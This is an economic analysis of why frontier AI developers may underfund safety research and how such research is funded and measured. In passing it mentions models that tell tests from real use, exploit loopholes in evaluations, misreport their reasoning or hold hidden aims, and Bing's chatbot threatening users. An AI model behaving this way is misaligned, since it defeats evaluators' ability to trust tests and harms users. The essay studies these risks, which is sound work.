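# How to pay for AI safety research that benefits every developer

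## Why would developers underpay for research that helps them all?

Alignment research is work on making AI systems reliably do what their developers and users intend. An evaluation is a test of what an AI model can do or how it behaves, used to judge its risks. For example, an evaluation might check whether a model could help a novice build a biological weapon, or whether it behaves differently when it detects that it is being tested. Alignment research and evaluations both deal mainly with general-purpose AI, which *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines as models and systems that can perform a wide variety of tasks. The handful of companies that train the most capable of these models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are called frontier developers.

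These companies face largely the same problems. Bengio and colleagues report that reliable testing before release has become harder because models more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations. If one developer found a fix, it would probably help the others too. Developers already pay for some of this research, but they may not have reason to pay for enough of it, a general problem with shared goods that economists have studied since the 1950s.

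### Goods that many can use at once

A public good is something that one party can use without leaving less for others, and that no one can easily be stopped from using. A published method for detecting when a model misreports its own reasoning is a public good because any developer can apply it without using it up. A club good can also be shared without being used up, but its members can exclude non-members. For example, developers might jointly hold a confidential bank of test questions and keep it from outsiders because models could train on the answers once the questions were public.

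A spillover is the benefit of a piece of research that goes to parties who did not pay for it. If one company designs and publishes a test of hacking ability, and a rival runs that test on its own model, the rival's saving is a spillover. Free riding means using what others have paid for without contributing. A developer free rides if it closes its monitoring team because it expects to copy a competitor's published methods. (Governments can do the same to one another.)

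Few real goods exactly fit the textbook definition of a public good. *Pure and Impure Public Goods*, a chapter by the economist James Buchanan, calls the definition highly restrictive. Safety research does not fit it exactly either. A company can keep a finding secret, so the finding becomes a public good only if someone publishes it. Even then, applying it takes skilled staff and computing power.

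The usual account of free riding also assumes a large group. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* describes a case in which each person's contribution may add a good deal to the total, but their own share of that addition is vanishingly small, so everyone holds back. With five developers, each one's share is large enough to make the problem milder than it is for, say, millions of taxpayers, but not to remove it.

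### Samuelson's condition

A firm that rents office space keeps renting until one more room is worth just what it costs. Nobody else can use the room, so nobody else's benefit needs counting. For a good that everyone uses at once this rule gives too little. Samuelson (1954), in *The pure theory of public expenditure*, put another in its place: provide the good until the marginal benefits of all its users, added together, equal its marginal cost. A marginal benefit is what one more unit is worth to a user, and the marginal cost is what that unit costs to provide. For *n* users:

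MB₁ + MB₂ + … + MBₙ = MC

A firm acting alone counts only its own benefit from the research. It stops paying for more when its marginal benefit equals the marginal cost (MB₁ = MC), even though one more unit would still benefit everyone else. Samuelson set out his theory in two and a half pages, and *Fifty Years after Samuelson's “The Pure Theory of Public Expenditure”* (2009) describes how a large literature grew from it despite strong early criticism.

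### Five developers and one project

Suppose a research project costs $100 million and would yield a published method for checking whether a model has hidden aims. The method is worth $40 million to each of five frontier developers and $1 billion to the public. (These figures are invented.) A developer that pays alone spends $100 million to gain $40 million, so none is willing to. Yet the method is worth $200 million to the five together. If each put in $20 million, each would gain $20 million after paying its share.

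That agreement is hard to reach because a firm can benefit without paying. If four firms split the cost at $25 million apiece, each would still gain $15 million, while the fifth would gain $40 million. Three firms could also come out ahead, at about $33 million apiece, but two would lose money. So every developer has some reason to hold back and hope that three others won't. The five could announce that the project dies unless all of them sign, which would make each firm's signature decisive, but the threat is not very believable because four would still gain by going ahead without the fifth. The economist Mancur Olson, who analysed such bargains in 1965, thought the outcome was indeterminate in groups of roughly this size. He reasoned that each member's refusal is noticeable enough to wreck the deal, and that a member who sees this may or may not pay.

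If the benefit fell to $15 million per developer and nothing else changed, the five together would gain $75 million from a project that costs $100 million. They would lose $25 million even under a perfect agreement, with no holdouts or haggling. The project therefore wouldn't happen, even though the public would still gain $1 billion from it.

In the final case, one developer's benefit rises to $120 million while the other four stay at $15 million each. Perhaps it has far more customers than the rest and so more to lose from an accident. It pays the whole $100 million for a net gain of $20 million, and the other four benefit without paying. Olson called a group "privileged" when at least one member gains so much from the good that it would pay the entire cost rather than go without.

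Two shortfalls can stop the project. The gap among developers arises because each developer ignores what its research is worth to the others, and it stops the project when the method is worth $40 million to each. The gap between industry and public would remain even if all developers acted as one, because they do not bear all the harm AI may do. This second gap stops the project when the method is worth $15 million to each.

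The two cases need different remedies. If the method is worth $40 million to each of the five developers, an organiser who could bind them to a contract would not need to contribute any money. If it is worth $15 million to each, a contract alone achieves nothing. Either someone outside the industry must add more than $25 million, or the law must make developers liable for more of the harm, so that the method becomes worth more than $20 million to each. If the five also cannot agree among themselves, an outsider who wants a single firm to run the project must contribute more than $85 million.

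One reason developers would not bear all the harm they cause is that a company can lose no more than it owns. Lawyers call this being judgment-proof, and *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) lists it among the distortions that can lead firms to take too little care.

Most research budgets are adjustable rather than all-or-nothing, so both gaps can open at once. Suppose the first dollar spent on a problem is worth $2 to each of the five developers, and the value of each further dollar falls steadily, reaching $1 when total spending is $50 million and zero at $100 million. A developer acting alone stops at $50 million, where another dollar is worth exactly a dollar to it. The other four then add nothing, for the same reason. Samuelson's condition, applied only to the five developers, is met at $90 million, where another dollar is worth 20 cents to each, or $1 in total. If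 the public's benefit from another dollar starts at $20 and falls steadily to zero at $200 million, the right total is $190 million. The gap among developers is then $40 million, and the gap between industry and public is $100 million.

Even in Olson's privileged group, the member that pays for everything decides how much to buy based on its own benefit. It may also keep the results to itself. If the developer with $120 million at stake thinks safer rivals would take customers from it, it can fund the work and keep the method secret, leaving the other four with nothing.

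### Why research is especially exposed

The economists Richard Nelson, in 1959, and Kenneth Arrow, in 1962, made the classic case that firms underinvest in research. Both were most concerned with basic research, which is done without a specific application in mind.

Nelson observed that successful basic research very often has practical value in many fields. A firm that sells in one field can profit from only one of these uses, so firms with many lines of business should be more willing to pay for basic research, since the results are likely to apply to something they sell, wherever the research leads. Akcigit, Hanley and Serrano-Velarde (2019), in *Back to Basics*, tested this on French firms and found that those active in more industries devote a larger share of their research spending to basic research. They repeat Nelson's example of Du Pont, which let the chemist Wallace Carothers explore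 a new field with no product in view because it expected any breakthrough there to be valuable to the company. His work led to nylon. A frontier developer whose single model serves programmers, hospitals and law firms looks broad in Nelson's sense, which suggests it would fund more basic work than a narrow firm. But breadth only helps a developer capture benefits through its own sales, so it gives the developer no added reason to pay for the research's value to rivals or bystanders.

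In *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention*, Arrow (1962) started from the fact that research produces information and gave three reasons why a market would buy too little of it.

One reason is that research is risky. Nobody can predict what it will find, and insurance against failure would weaken the incentive to succeed. He thought the best a private economy can do is house research in large corporations that run many projects, each small relative to the company's revenue, so that the corporation in effect insures itself.

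Another reason is that the producer of information cannot hold on to its value. Any buyer can reproduce the information at little or no cost and so break the seller's monopoly. Using it reveals part of it, and employees take it with them when they change firms. Patents help only in part. Arrow imagined tests showing that a metal resists high heat. Users of the metal could perhaps be charged, but no workable patent system could charge a second inventor who uses the discovery as a prompt to test chemically related metals. A developer offered an alignment method for sale also can't judge what it is worth until it has seen the method, and by then it can use the method without paying.

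The third reason is that information costs the same to produce however many people use it. Once it exists, the efficient price is roughly zero. To the extent that a firm manages to charge more than that for its research, the research goes underused, because the price shuts out developers who could have used it at no extra cost. That loss is tolerable for most inventions, but for a safety method it might mean that the developer least willing to pay goes without.

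Arrow thought these problems were most severe for basic research, because its results are used mainly in further research. They have commercial value to the firm that produced them only if other firms can't use them, and keeping them from other firms slows everyone's later work. He concluded that society would get the right amount of research only if the government, or some other agency not governed by profit and loss, financed it. He acknowledged that this left open how much such a body should spend and how it would keep the spending efficient.

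If the developers merged, the new company would count all five benefits, so it would fund the project worth $40 million to each. But the merger would not change the gap between industry and public. Arrow also found a drawback within the industry. Setting aside the difficulty of charging for information, he showed that a monopolist gains less from a cost-cutting invention than an inventor who licenses it to competing firms, because the invention partly replaces profits the monopolist already earns.

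Nelson (2006), in *Reflections on “The Simple Economics of Basic Scientific Research”*, stood by most of his early paper, including the view that universities and public laboratories are generally better homes for basic research because they are used to making their findings fully public. But he had come to think it distorting to treat these institutions only as remedies for market failure. He also no longer believed that basic research proceeds with little thought of use, since much of it starts from practical problems, as in cancer research or computer science. Alignment research seems to be similarly mixed. Some of it helps make a product that customers will pay for, and some is useful mainly to other researchers, so the argument for underinvestment applies much more strongly to the second kind.

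Trout applies the older reasoning to AI and expects frontier developers to do too little safety research, because its fixed costs come up front while much of the benefit goes to others. Trout, who works for a company in the AI insurance business and wants an insurance mandate, has an interest in the conclusion, though this step of the argument is close to textbook economics.

### How large spillovers are

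Spillovers are hard to measure because a firm's research helps other firms by giving them ideas and hurts them by taking their customers. Economists call the second effect business stealing. If it were larger than the first, companies might be doing too much research, as in an arms race.

Bloom, Schankerman and Van Reenen (2013), in *Identifying Technology Spillovers and Product Market Rivalry*, separated the benefit other firms get from a firm's research from the harm it does to competitors. They measured how close American firms were in technology by comparing the classes of their patents, and how close they were in the market by comparing the industries in which they sold. Some pairs of firms were close in only one of these ways. Research by a firm with similar patents but different customers should mostly help the other firm, while research by a firm with the same customers but different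 patents should mostly hurt it. To identify cause rather than correlation, they used changes in federal and state tax incentives, which altered the cost of research for reasons unrelated to a firm's prospects. The benefit from knowledge spillovers clearly outweighed the harm to competitors, and the return to society was at least twice the return to the firm that paid for the research.

Lucking, Bloom and Van Reenen (2019), in *Have R&D Spillovers Declined in the 21st Century?*, repeated the exercise with data through 2015 and 1,985 firms in place of 705. They put the return on an extra dollar of research at 58% a year for society and 14% for the firm. The sum behind these figures is short, and Lucking, Bloom and Van Reenen (2018), in *Have R&D Spillovers Changed?*, an earlier version, sets it out:

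Social return = 2.345 × (0.015 + 0.231) = 57.7%

Private return = 2.345 × (0.015 + 0.5 × 0.086) = 13.6%

The 2.345 is the median firm's yearly sales divided by its accumulated stock of research. A firm's output grows by 0.015% when its own stock grows by 1%, and by 0.231% when the research of its technological neighbours grows by 1%. Its market value falls by 0.086% when its market rivals' research grows by 1%, and the calculation counts half of this fall as output lost to those rivals.

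In this calculation, about three quarters of the private return is business taken from competitors. A developer that publishes an alignment method for everyone to use takes no business from anyone, so by the same arithmetic its private return would be lower than 14%. This is a loose extrapolation. The calculation assumes that all firms are alike in size and in their links to one another, and that the estimated effects are causal. The tax-based check supported the effect on productivity, which the social return is based on, but it cut the estimated effect of neighbours' research on market value by two thirds.

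In the same data, Lucking and colleagues found that when a firm's technological neighbours did 10% more research, the firm tended to do 12.5% more research relative to its sales. If firms were simply free riding, they would substitute their neighbours' research for their own and spend less when the neighbours spent more. A likely reason they don't is that a firm needs its own researchers to understand and use what others discover. However, the link had weakened by the end of the period, and for 2010 to 2015 Lucking and colleagues could not rule out that it was zero.

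The broad finding does not depend on this one method. Zvi Griliches, a pioneer of such measurement, concluded from earlier studies that spillovers exist, may be quite large, and keep social returns well above private ones. ITIF's *Five Free Market Myths About Increasing Federal Research Funding* (2021), from a think tank that argues for more public research money, quotes that conclusion, and later estimates agree with it. However, all of these figures measure output, and none isolates safety research. They leave out the public harm prevented by avoiding a disaster, so they help show what firms' research is worth to other firms, but reveal hardly anything about the gap between its value to industry and its value to the public.

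The kind of research matters as well as the amount. Using French data from 2000 to 2006, Akcigit and colleagues estimate that firms don't account for 68% of the spillovers from basic research across industries. In their model, firms do too little basic research and slightly too much applied research, and subsidizing all research at one rate increases the excess of applied research. The best subsidy rates they find are 49% for basic research and 11% for applied. If AI is at all similar, a general tax credit for AI research would mostly pay for more of the work that developers already have good reason to do.

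## Which safety research do developers already pay for?

Developers already pay for a good deal of safety research, including some that helps their rivals. In the hypothetical $100 million project, no company would pay alone because each would keep only $40 million of the benefit. The share a developer keeps varies by type of research. When customers will pay for the result, that share can be large enough for the developer to fund the research without any agreement.

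Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024), in *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, collected 80 safety papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. They sorted the papers by topic and asked how each kind of work might help a company's reputation, its compliance with regulation or the usefulness of its products.

The largest group of papers (39%) was about training models on human judgments. This makes chatbots less offensive and much more helpful, so the developer soon earns its money back. Another 13% were about robustness, which means keeping a model reliable on unusual or hostile inputs. Companies that build on a model also want it to be robust. Microsoft's reputation suffered when its Bing chatbot threatened users soon after launch.

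Interpretability, the attempt to use the numbers inside a model to work out what it is computing, made up 24% of the papers. It benefits the developer less directly. Most customers never notice it, but it impresses researchers the company would like to hire, and understanding models better may eventually help in building them. Anthropic wrote most of these papers, and Delaney and colleagues suggest that this may reflect the company's values and history more than any incentive companies generally have.

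Evaluations made up 11%. A developer gains from showing that its model is safe but gains little from a test its model might fail, so it has some reason to keep the tests easy.

The other topics accounted for few papers. Safety by design, which includes attempts to prove mathematically that a system will behave in certain ways, made up 3% of the total. Model organisms of misalignment, which are models that researchers deliberately make deceptive or otherwise harmful so they can test remedies, made up 1%. There were no papers on risks from AI systems interacting with one another. Some safety work could even reduce a product's value. Customers want AI agents that pursue goals persistently, and curbing a model's tendency to seek power may make it worse at that.

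Delaney and colleagues expected model organisms, multi-agent safety and safety by design to progress slowly without outside money. That now looks too pessimistic for model organisms. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), Anthropic funds four-month fellowships that cover model organisms, and staff from OpenAI and Google DeepMind mentor outside researchers on the same topic. Commercial incentives seem to explain much, but not all, of what developers fund, and Delaney and colleagues deliberately left the values of founders and employees out of their analysis.

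### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) began as a safety technique and became a standard part of commercial training. After its initial training, a language model continues text rather than answering questions. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives an example in which a model completes a sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006. The model names George W. Bush, then rambles about gambling law and plant breeders' rights. A model that has been through RLHF and related training names Bush, gives his dates in office and stops.

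*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI applied the method to GPT-3. About 40 contractors wrote examples of good answers, and the researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate them. The contractors then ranked several answers to the same request, and the researchers trained a second model, called a reward model, to predict those rankings. The reward model then scored new answers from GPT-3, and the researchers trained GPT-3 further to produce answers with higher scores. The reward model replaced human judges, who could not have scored so many answers.

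The contractors preferred the answers of a small model trained this way to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger. On tasks where the answer should come only from a supplied text, the new models made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. The final stage of training the largest version took 60 petaflop/s-days of computation, while training GPT-3 had taken 3,640. Ouyang and colleagues concluded that, for their customers' tasks, spending more on alignment was more cost-effective than training larger models. In terms of Samuelson's condition, OpenAI's own marginal benefit exceeded the cost, so the work was worth funding without counting the benefits to others.

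However, the new models also affected people who were not OpenAI's customers. In most cases the models followed instructions even when this could cause harm, and when told to be as biased as possible, they produced more toxic text than GPT-3. The training made them better at doing what the user wanted, which protects other people only if the user means well.

OpenAI's rivals gained a great deal from its research on RLHF without sharing the cost. By the time the paper came out, one of its authors had moved to Anthropic, an example of Arrow's point that employees take information with them. Meta used RLHF in its models a year later, and *Llama 2* (2023) describes the procedure in detail so that others can build on it. Lambert reports that a large industry now sells RLHF and related training as a service.

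A developer can publish a method but keep the trained reward model and the data behind it private, which gives it a head start over anyone who has only read the paper. In *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback*, Lambert, Gilbert and Zick (2023) noted that very few descriptions or open versions of reward models existed, although people often called them central to performance.

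RLHF's commercial success also led critics to argue that it had sped up AI development. Paul Christiano, who had worked on RLHF at OpenAI, defended it in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*. One critic replied that RLHF was almost the only difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, and that ChatGPT had drawn roughly $10 billion of extra investment into AI. Christiano thought that training on good example dialogues would have worked about as well. He was willing to accept that ChatGPT had raised AI investment by 2–5%, and guessed that its release had brought advanced AI forward by one to four weeks. The critic later pointed to Bing's chatbot, which seemed to have been trained without RLHF and was much less usable. That would be good evidence of RLHF's commercial value, but it rests on an outsider's guess about how Microsoft trained the chatbot.

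If the critic is right about the commercial value, developers now have a strong reason to pay for this kind of work themselves. But the critic also argued that no other capabilities-focused company except Anthropic, where many of the same people worked, had set up its own RLHF training between the releases of GPT-3 and ChatGPT. If so, research that later pays for itself may need someone to fund it before its value is obvious.

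### What customers will pay for

Much of a developer's revenue comes from other businesses that build products on its model. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, models how much safety these businesses and their supplier would buy. In his example, competing travel agencies use the same AI model to run their customer-service chatbots. If a chatbot gives a traveller bad legal advice about cancelling a booking, the agency's reputation suffers. The model has four steps:

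1. The provider decides how much to spend on making its AI model safer.
2. It bargains with each agency separately over the fee.
3. Each agency decides how much safety training of its own to add.
4. The agencies compete by deciding how much to sell.

An agency's cost per sale, before the fee, is:

cost = a + b / (k + n^ρ)^β

Here *k* is the amount of safety data the agency pays for, and *n* is the amount the provider pays for. The exponent *ρ* lies between 0 and 1 and makes the provider's general-purpose data less useful to the agency than the agency's own data. The cost with a perfectly trained model is *a*. The parameter *b* sets how much accidents add to that cost, and *β* sets how quickly more data reduces accidents.

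Safety training lowers an agency's costs, which lets it take business from the others. Suppose five agencies sell holidays that are moderately close substitutes (0.5 on Tsoy's scale from 0 to 1), and doubling the safety data halves the cost of accidents. Tsoy's formulas imply that 57 cents of every extra dollar of profit an agency earns from lower costs comes from the other four agencies. Each agency counts the full dollar, although the industry gains only 43 cents, so each ends up with about 53% more safety data than would maximise the industry's profit.

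That is not necessarily too much, because industry profit leaves out what travellers gain from lower prices. If we include that gain, the agencies in this example buy about 3% too little. They would buy too much even by this measure if their holidays were closer substitutes.

The provider's spending improves the AI model for all five agencies, but it spends the money before it bargains over fees. If each bargain splits the gain evenly, the provider bears the whole cost of extra safety training and keeps half the benefit. With *ρ* at 0.5 and flat subscription fees, it buys about a quarter of the data that would maximise the industry's profit, provided the agencies still do some training themselves. The agencies would pay the provider to do more if they could act together, but each bargains alone.

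When the provider spends more, the agencies spend less. As long as the agencies still pay for some training of their own, the chatbots end up no safer, and the provider's extra work only saves the agencies money. A subsidy to the provider would therefore make the chatbots no safer unless it were large enough for the provider to do more than the agencies would have done anyway. In the same situation, a subsidy to the agencies would make the chatbots safer.

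The shortfall in this model is between a developer and its customers, so a better contract could close it. The model has only one developer, so the gap among developers does not appear. Tsoy also excludes catastrophic risks, and the agencies in the model care about accidents only because they lead to fines or damage the agencies' reputations. If someone used an AI model to help make a pathogen, most of the victims would have no dealings with the company that supplied the AI. Trout likewise argues that markets encourage care over small risks and product accidents, but provide too little discipline where a catastrophe would harm outsiders.

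### The race to the top

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), argues that competition can also raise standards, which he calls a "Race to the Top". Other companies can adopt the safety methods Anthropic publishes, and they come under pressure to match its practices because those practices attract staff. Amodei asks recruits who chose Anthropic for a particular practice to tell the companies they turned down why. He writes that once a few have done so, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect.

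If he is right, a company gets a private reward for producing a public good, and the company plans on being copied. But the reward depends on what recruits and customers can see, and it should shrink as rivals catch up, since nobody chooses an employer for something that every employer offers. It also need not depend on how much harm the research prevents.

There is some evidence that companies match each other's safety practices. Bengio and colleagues report that 12 companies published or updated frameworks for managing the risks of advanced AI in 2025. Several also released models with extra safeguards after tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. Those safeguards mainly protect outsiders, so developers already spend something on the public's behalf. Imitation may not be the only cause, however, because the Future of Life Institute notes that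 companies were expanding their frameworks in 2026 as legal deadlines approached in the United States and the European Union.

The same index shows developers lowering the standards that would cost them the most to keep. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause when a model becomes too dangerous. Google DeepMind wrote in its first framework that it "would" put development on hold in certain cases, changed this to "may" in its second, and made no such commitment in its third. OpenAI's 2025 framework allows it to adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. In 2026, Anthropic replaced its promise to pause unilaterally with one that depends on whether it has a significant lead. Under clauses like these, one company's low standard gives the others a reason to lower theirs.

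Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) interprets these findings as a sign that the voluntary system is eroding before governments have built a lasting replacement. The findings are less damaging to the case for voluntary research, because a pause could make a company lose its market position, while a paper costs relatively little and may attract recruits. The race to the top may work reasonably well for cheap, visible contributions but poorly for expensive ones.

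Amodei accepts part of this. He writes that commercial pressure towards a race to the bottom is very real, and that Anthropic does more to raise other developers' standards when it leads, although leading also accelerates the field. His essay mainly proposes legislation, which suggests he does not expect Anthropic's example alone to be enough.

### What companies publish and what they withhold

Developers publish very different amounts of safety research, which suggests that they don't match each other's research. The Future of Life Institute counted technical safety publications relevant to extreme risks from January 2023 to May 2026 and found 46 from Anthropic, 40 from Google DeepMind and 28 from OpenAI. Meta had nine and Alibaba four. The other four companies, xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, had none. The top three therefore produced 90% of the total, and the other companies can read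 their work for free.

The paper count is consistent with free riding but doesn't prove it, because a company might keep its safety research private and a total doesn't measure how useful each paper was. Still, the leaders' papers clearly matter to the field. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) found that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each had far more citations for safety and reliability research than leading universities did.

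By the institute's count, Anthropic's publications rose from seven in 2023 to 20 in 2025, while Google DeepMind's fell from 13 to nine. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* also found signs that companies and universities published less AI research of all kinds in 2024 than in 2023, with a particularly steep fall at Google DeepMind.

Publications are a poor guide to how much developers spend on safety research. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* tried to measure safety's share of the research on three companies' websites, using a language model to sort 59 items from OpenAI, 86 from Anthropic and 233 from Google DeepMind by title. A commenter pointed out that none of the three publishes most of its work on making language models more capable. Leaving that work out makes safety look like a larger part of a company's research than it is. Google DeepMind also publishes a lot of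 unrelated science, which makes safety's share of its research look smaller.

Delaney and colleagues note that a company may withhold a finding that makes models both safer and more capable, because publishing it would help competitors. It may also keep a defence secret so that attackers cannot study it. Interpretability research is comparatively easy to publish. So companies are probably more likely to publish work with little immediate commercial value, and a method that is both safer and more profitable may take longer to reach rivals.

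Some companies also fund outside researchers. In February 2026, OpenAI committed $7.5 million to the Alignment Project, a fund the UK AI Security Institute created for independent research. Google DeepMind runs a safety research fund that gives out $5–15 million a year. It is hard to explain this funding as a way for the companies to improve their own products, though it may earn them some goodwill.

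Outside ratings fit the broad pattern. The Future of Life Institute's panel of seven experts gave Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind grades from B− to B+ for sharing information, but D+, D+ and D for existential safety, which covers their plans and research for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities. These grades partly reflect the institute's own priorities. Its indicators include whether a company's leaders endorsed a 2025 statement on superintelligence and whether the company answered the institute's survey. The publication counts are stronger evidence because they don't depend on the panel's opinions.

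### Who gains from each kind of research

Developers are willing to pay for safety research that improves a product, and partly willing to pay for much of the rest. The table below sorts safety research by how much of its value the payer keeps, starting with the kinds developers have most reason to fund. The placements are judgments, and a topic can move up the table as it matures, as RLHF did.

| Kind of research | Who gains | Will a developer pay alone? | Which gap applies |
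|---|---|---|---|
| Training that makes models more useful and better behaved, such as RLHF | The developer and its customers, then rivals who copy the method | Yes, once the method works | Mostly the gap among developers, in the early stages |
| Safeguards that customers demand, such as preventing bad advice | Customers, and the developer through higher fees | Largely, though it may leave some to customers | Little of either; the main shortfall is between developer and customers |
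| Interpretability | The developer through hiring and better designs, rivals, and the public | In part | Both, but mainly the gap among developers |
| Evaluations | The developer, rivals who reuse the tests, regulators and the public | In part, with some reason to make the tests easy | Both |
| Theory of alignment | Potentially every developer and the public, perhaps years later | Rarely | Both |
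| Work on risks to outsiders, such as engineered pandemics or loss of control | Mainly the public | Some, for reasons of reputation, regulation or conviction | Mainly the gap between industry and public |

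## Is too little being spent, and how would anyone know?

Developers already fund the safety research that earns them a return, and economic theory suggests they will underfund the rest, but it doesn't show by how much. To show that the field gets too little money, someone would have to know how much it receives now, how much would be worth spending, and how much more it could use well.

### What safety research receives now

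EA Crux Project's *Safety Spending at Scale*, a wiki page, puts worldwide AI safety spending in 2025 at $700 million to $1.25 billion. This total is the sum of four ranges: $400–700 million inside frontier developers, $150–250 million from charities, $100–200 million from governments and $50–100 million from universities. The wiki rates the page's quality at 55 out of 100, so these ranges are best treated as guesses.

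Anthropic's figures allow a rough check on the first range. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026) includes a snapshot of how the company divides its computing power. In one week in July, about 6% of the computing power it used for AI research and development went to safety research, according to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). The research group Epoch AI cites press reports that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on training models in 2025. If the 6% share applied to that money, Anthropic alone would have spent about $250 million on computing for safety research, not counting salaries. That makes $400–700 million for all frontier developers plausible, or even low.

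The 6% depends heavily on what counts as safety. Anthropic left out work that makes models both safer and more capable, as well as the computing used to run the safety classifiers that screen for misuse. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose a similar rule for company disclosures, under which anything that helps capabilities counts as capabilities research, though they acknowledge many edge cases. RLHF would count as capabilities research under this rule, although training on human judgments was the largest topic among the safety papers that Delaney and colleagues collected. A company that wanted to report a higher safety share could count all of its RLHF work as safety.

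Computing is also an imperfect measure of effort. According to IT之家, Anthropic cautions that safety research usually needs much less computing than training a frontier model, so safety could have a larger share of the staff than of the chips. But the number of safety staff looks small too. Olson (2026) estimated in a Bloomberg column, *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*, that the people working on making AI safe might all fit on one transatlantic flight.

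Charitable money is easier to trace because many funders list their grants. The main funders' disclosures and estimates for 2025 add up to roughly $550 million, with some double counting because funders give to one another. About $400 million of this came from Coefficient Giving, including money from a fund that also covers other catastrophic risks. *AI safety philanthropic capital* (PierreChuzeville, 2026) uses a stricter definition of AI safety and starts from only $220 million for the same year. The main funders' plans for 2026 come to about $1.8 billion, but some of these numbers are extrapolations. For example, the estimate for one large funder doubles what it gave in the first half of the year.

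### The 100-to-1 ratio

People often say that companies spend $100 on making AI more capable for every $1 they spend on safety. It is unclear who first calculated this ratio, and it has no standard definition. Other versions differ enormously.

EA Crux Project's *Safety Research & Resources* attributes a 10,000 to 1 ratio to the computer scientist Stuart Russell. The same page compares more than $100 billion of company spending on advanced AI with about $10 million of public-sector safety research, which gives the same ratio. If those are the figures behind it, the ratio leaves out all the safety research that companies and charities pay for. Another page of the wiki says safety spending is 100 to 600 times below investment in capabilities. It assumes $500 million to $1 billion for safety, which implies $100–300 billion for capabilities, probably including data centres as well as research.

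Developers' own costs give a lower ratio. Anthropic's total expenses in 2025 were about $9.7 billion. OpenAI's president testified that the company would spend $50 billion on computing in 2026, three times as much as in 2025, according to Epoch AI. That implies about $17 billion for 2025. Together, the two companies' 2025 figures are about 40 to 65 times the wiki's estimate of safety spending inside frontier developers. The comparison is crude because it includes the cost of serving customers and leaves out Google and Meta. Anthropic's split of its research computing gives a ratio of about 16 to 1.

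So 100 to 1 is believable for the industry's total investment but looks too high for research at Anthropic. A lopsided ratio doesn't prove underinvestment, because training a large model is expensive and a safety method might cost very little to develop. Samuelson's condition concerns what one more dollar of safety research would achieve, which the ratio doesn't measure.

### Jones's calculation

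In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), the Stanford economist Charles Jones asks what a purely selfish person would pay to lower the risk of dying in an AI catastrophe. He starts from the Covid-19 pandemic, when Americans gave up nearly 4% of GDP by limiting economic activity in response to a disease that killed about 0.3% of those at risk. Many experts think AI poses at least as great a danger over the next decade.

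US agencies value a life at about $10 million when they assess safety rules. Avoiding a 1% risk of death is therefore worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than a year's GDP per person ($85,000). The amount worth spending also depends on how much good the spending does. Jones's condition for the best amount is:

s / (1 − s) = η × δ × V

Here *s* is the share of income that goes to reducing the risk, *δ* is the risk itself, and *η* is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. *V* is the value of a person's remaining life divided by a year's consumption, or about 180 ($10 million divided by $56,000). Jones sets *δ* at 1% and *η* at 0.01, which he considers a low estimate. Multiplying *δ*, *η* and *V* gives 1.8% of GDP.

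His full model replaces the fixed *η* with a curve:

δ(x) = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀e^(−αx)

With no spending, the risk is *δ₀*. Spending can remove up to a fraction *φ* of it, and *α* sets how quickly the risk falls as spending *x* rises. The baseline assumes that the risk is 1%, that half of it is removable, that spending an entire year's GDP would remove half of the removable part, and that the danger arrives after ten years. The best level of spending is then 15.8% of GDP a year for those ten years, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%.

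Jones then changed one assumption at a time:

| Assumption | Baseline | Best share of GDP if lower | Best share of GDP if higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk with no spending | 1% | 8.3% (risk of 0.5%) | 23.2% (risk of 2%) |
| Part of the risk that money can remove | 50% | 5.9% (20% removable) | 20.8% (80% removable) |
| Part of the removable risk that a year's GDP removes | 50% | 7.2% (20% removed) | 12.5% (80% removed) |
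| Value of a life | $10 million | 8.3% ($5 million) | 20.2% ($15 million) |
| Years until the danger arrives | 10 | 16.9% (5 years) | 10.2% (20 years) |

He also ran the model 10 million times with assumptions drawn at random, including risks between 0 and 2%. The best share averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% in about two thirds of the runs and zero in the other third, where the risk was very small or money did little to reduce it.

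However, the March 2025 version of the model seems to have a units error. Spending 15.8% of income for ten years would cost each person about $88,000, using Jones's figure for yearly consumption. Their risk of death would fall by a third of a percentage point, which is worth about $33,000 at $10 million a life, so a selfish person would refuse. The model measures spending as a share of ten years' income but the value of life in single years of consumption, so it overvalues life by a factor of ten.

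With consistent units, the best share is zero in the baseline, where the first dollar buys only about 42 cents' worth of safety, and in every other case in the table. The rough estimate of 1.8% shrinks to 0.18% a year. Spending becomes worthwhile once the risk passes about 2.4%, and at a risk of 5% the best share is 8.3%. Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers whose median estimates of existential risk were 5% or 10%, depending on the question. His argument therefore still supports very heavy spending if a risk that large falls within the next decade, but not at the 1% he assumes.

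The model is probably too pessimistic in another way. On its curve, the first dollar is only about 2% more effective than the trillionth. In practice, funders usually support the most promising projects first, so the next billion dollars should achieve much more than the thousandth billion.

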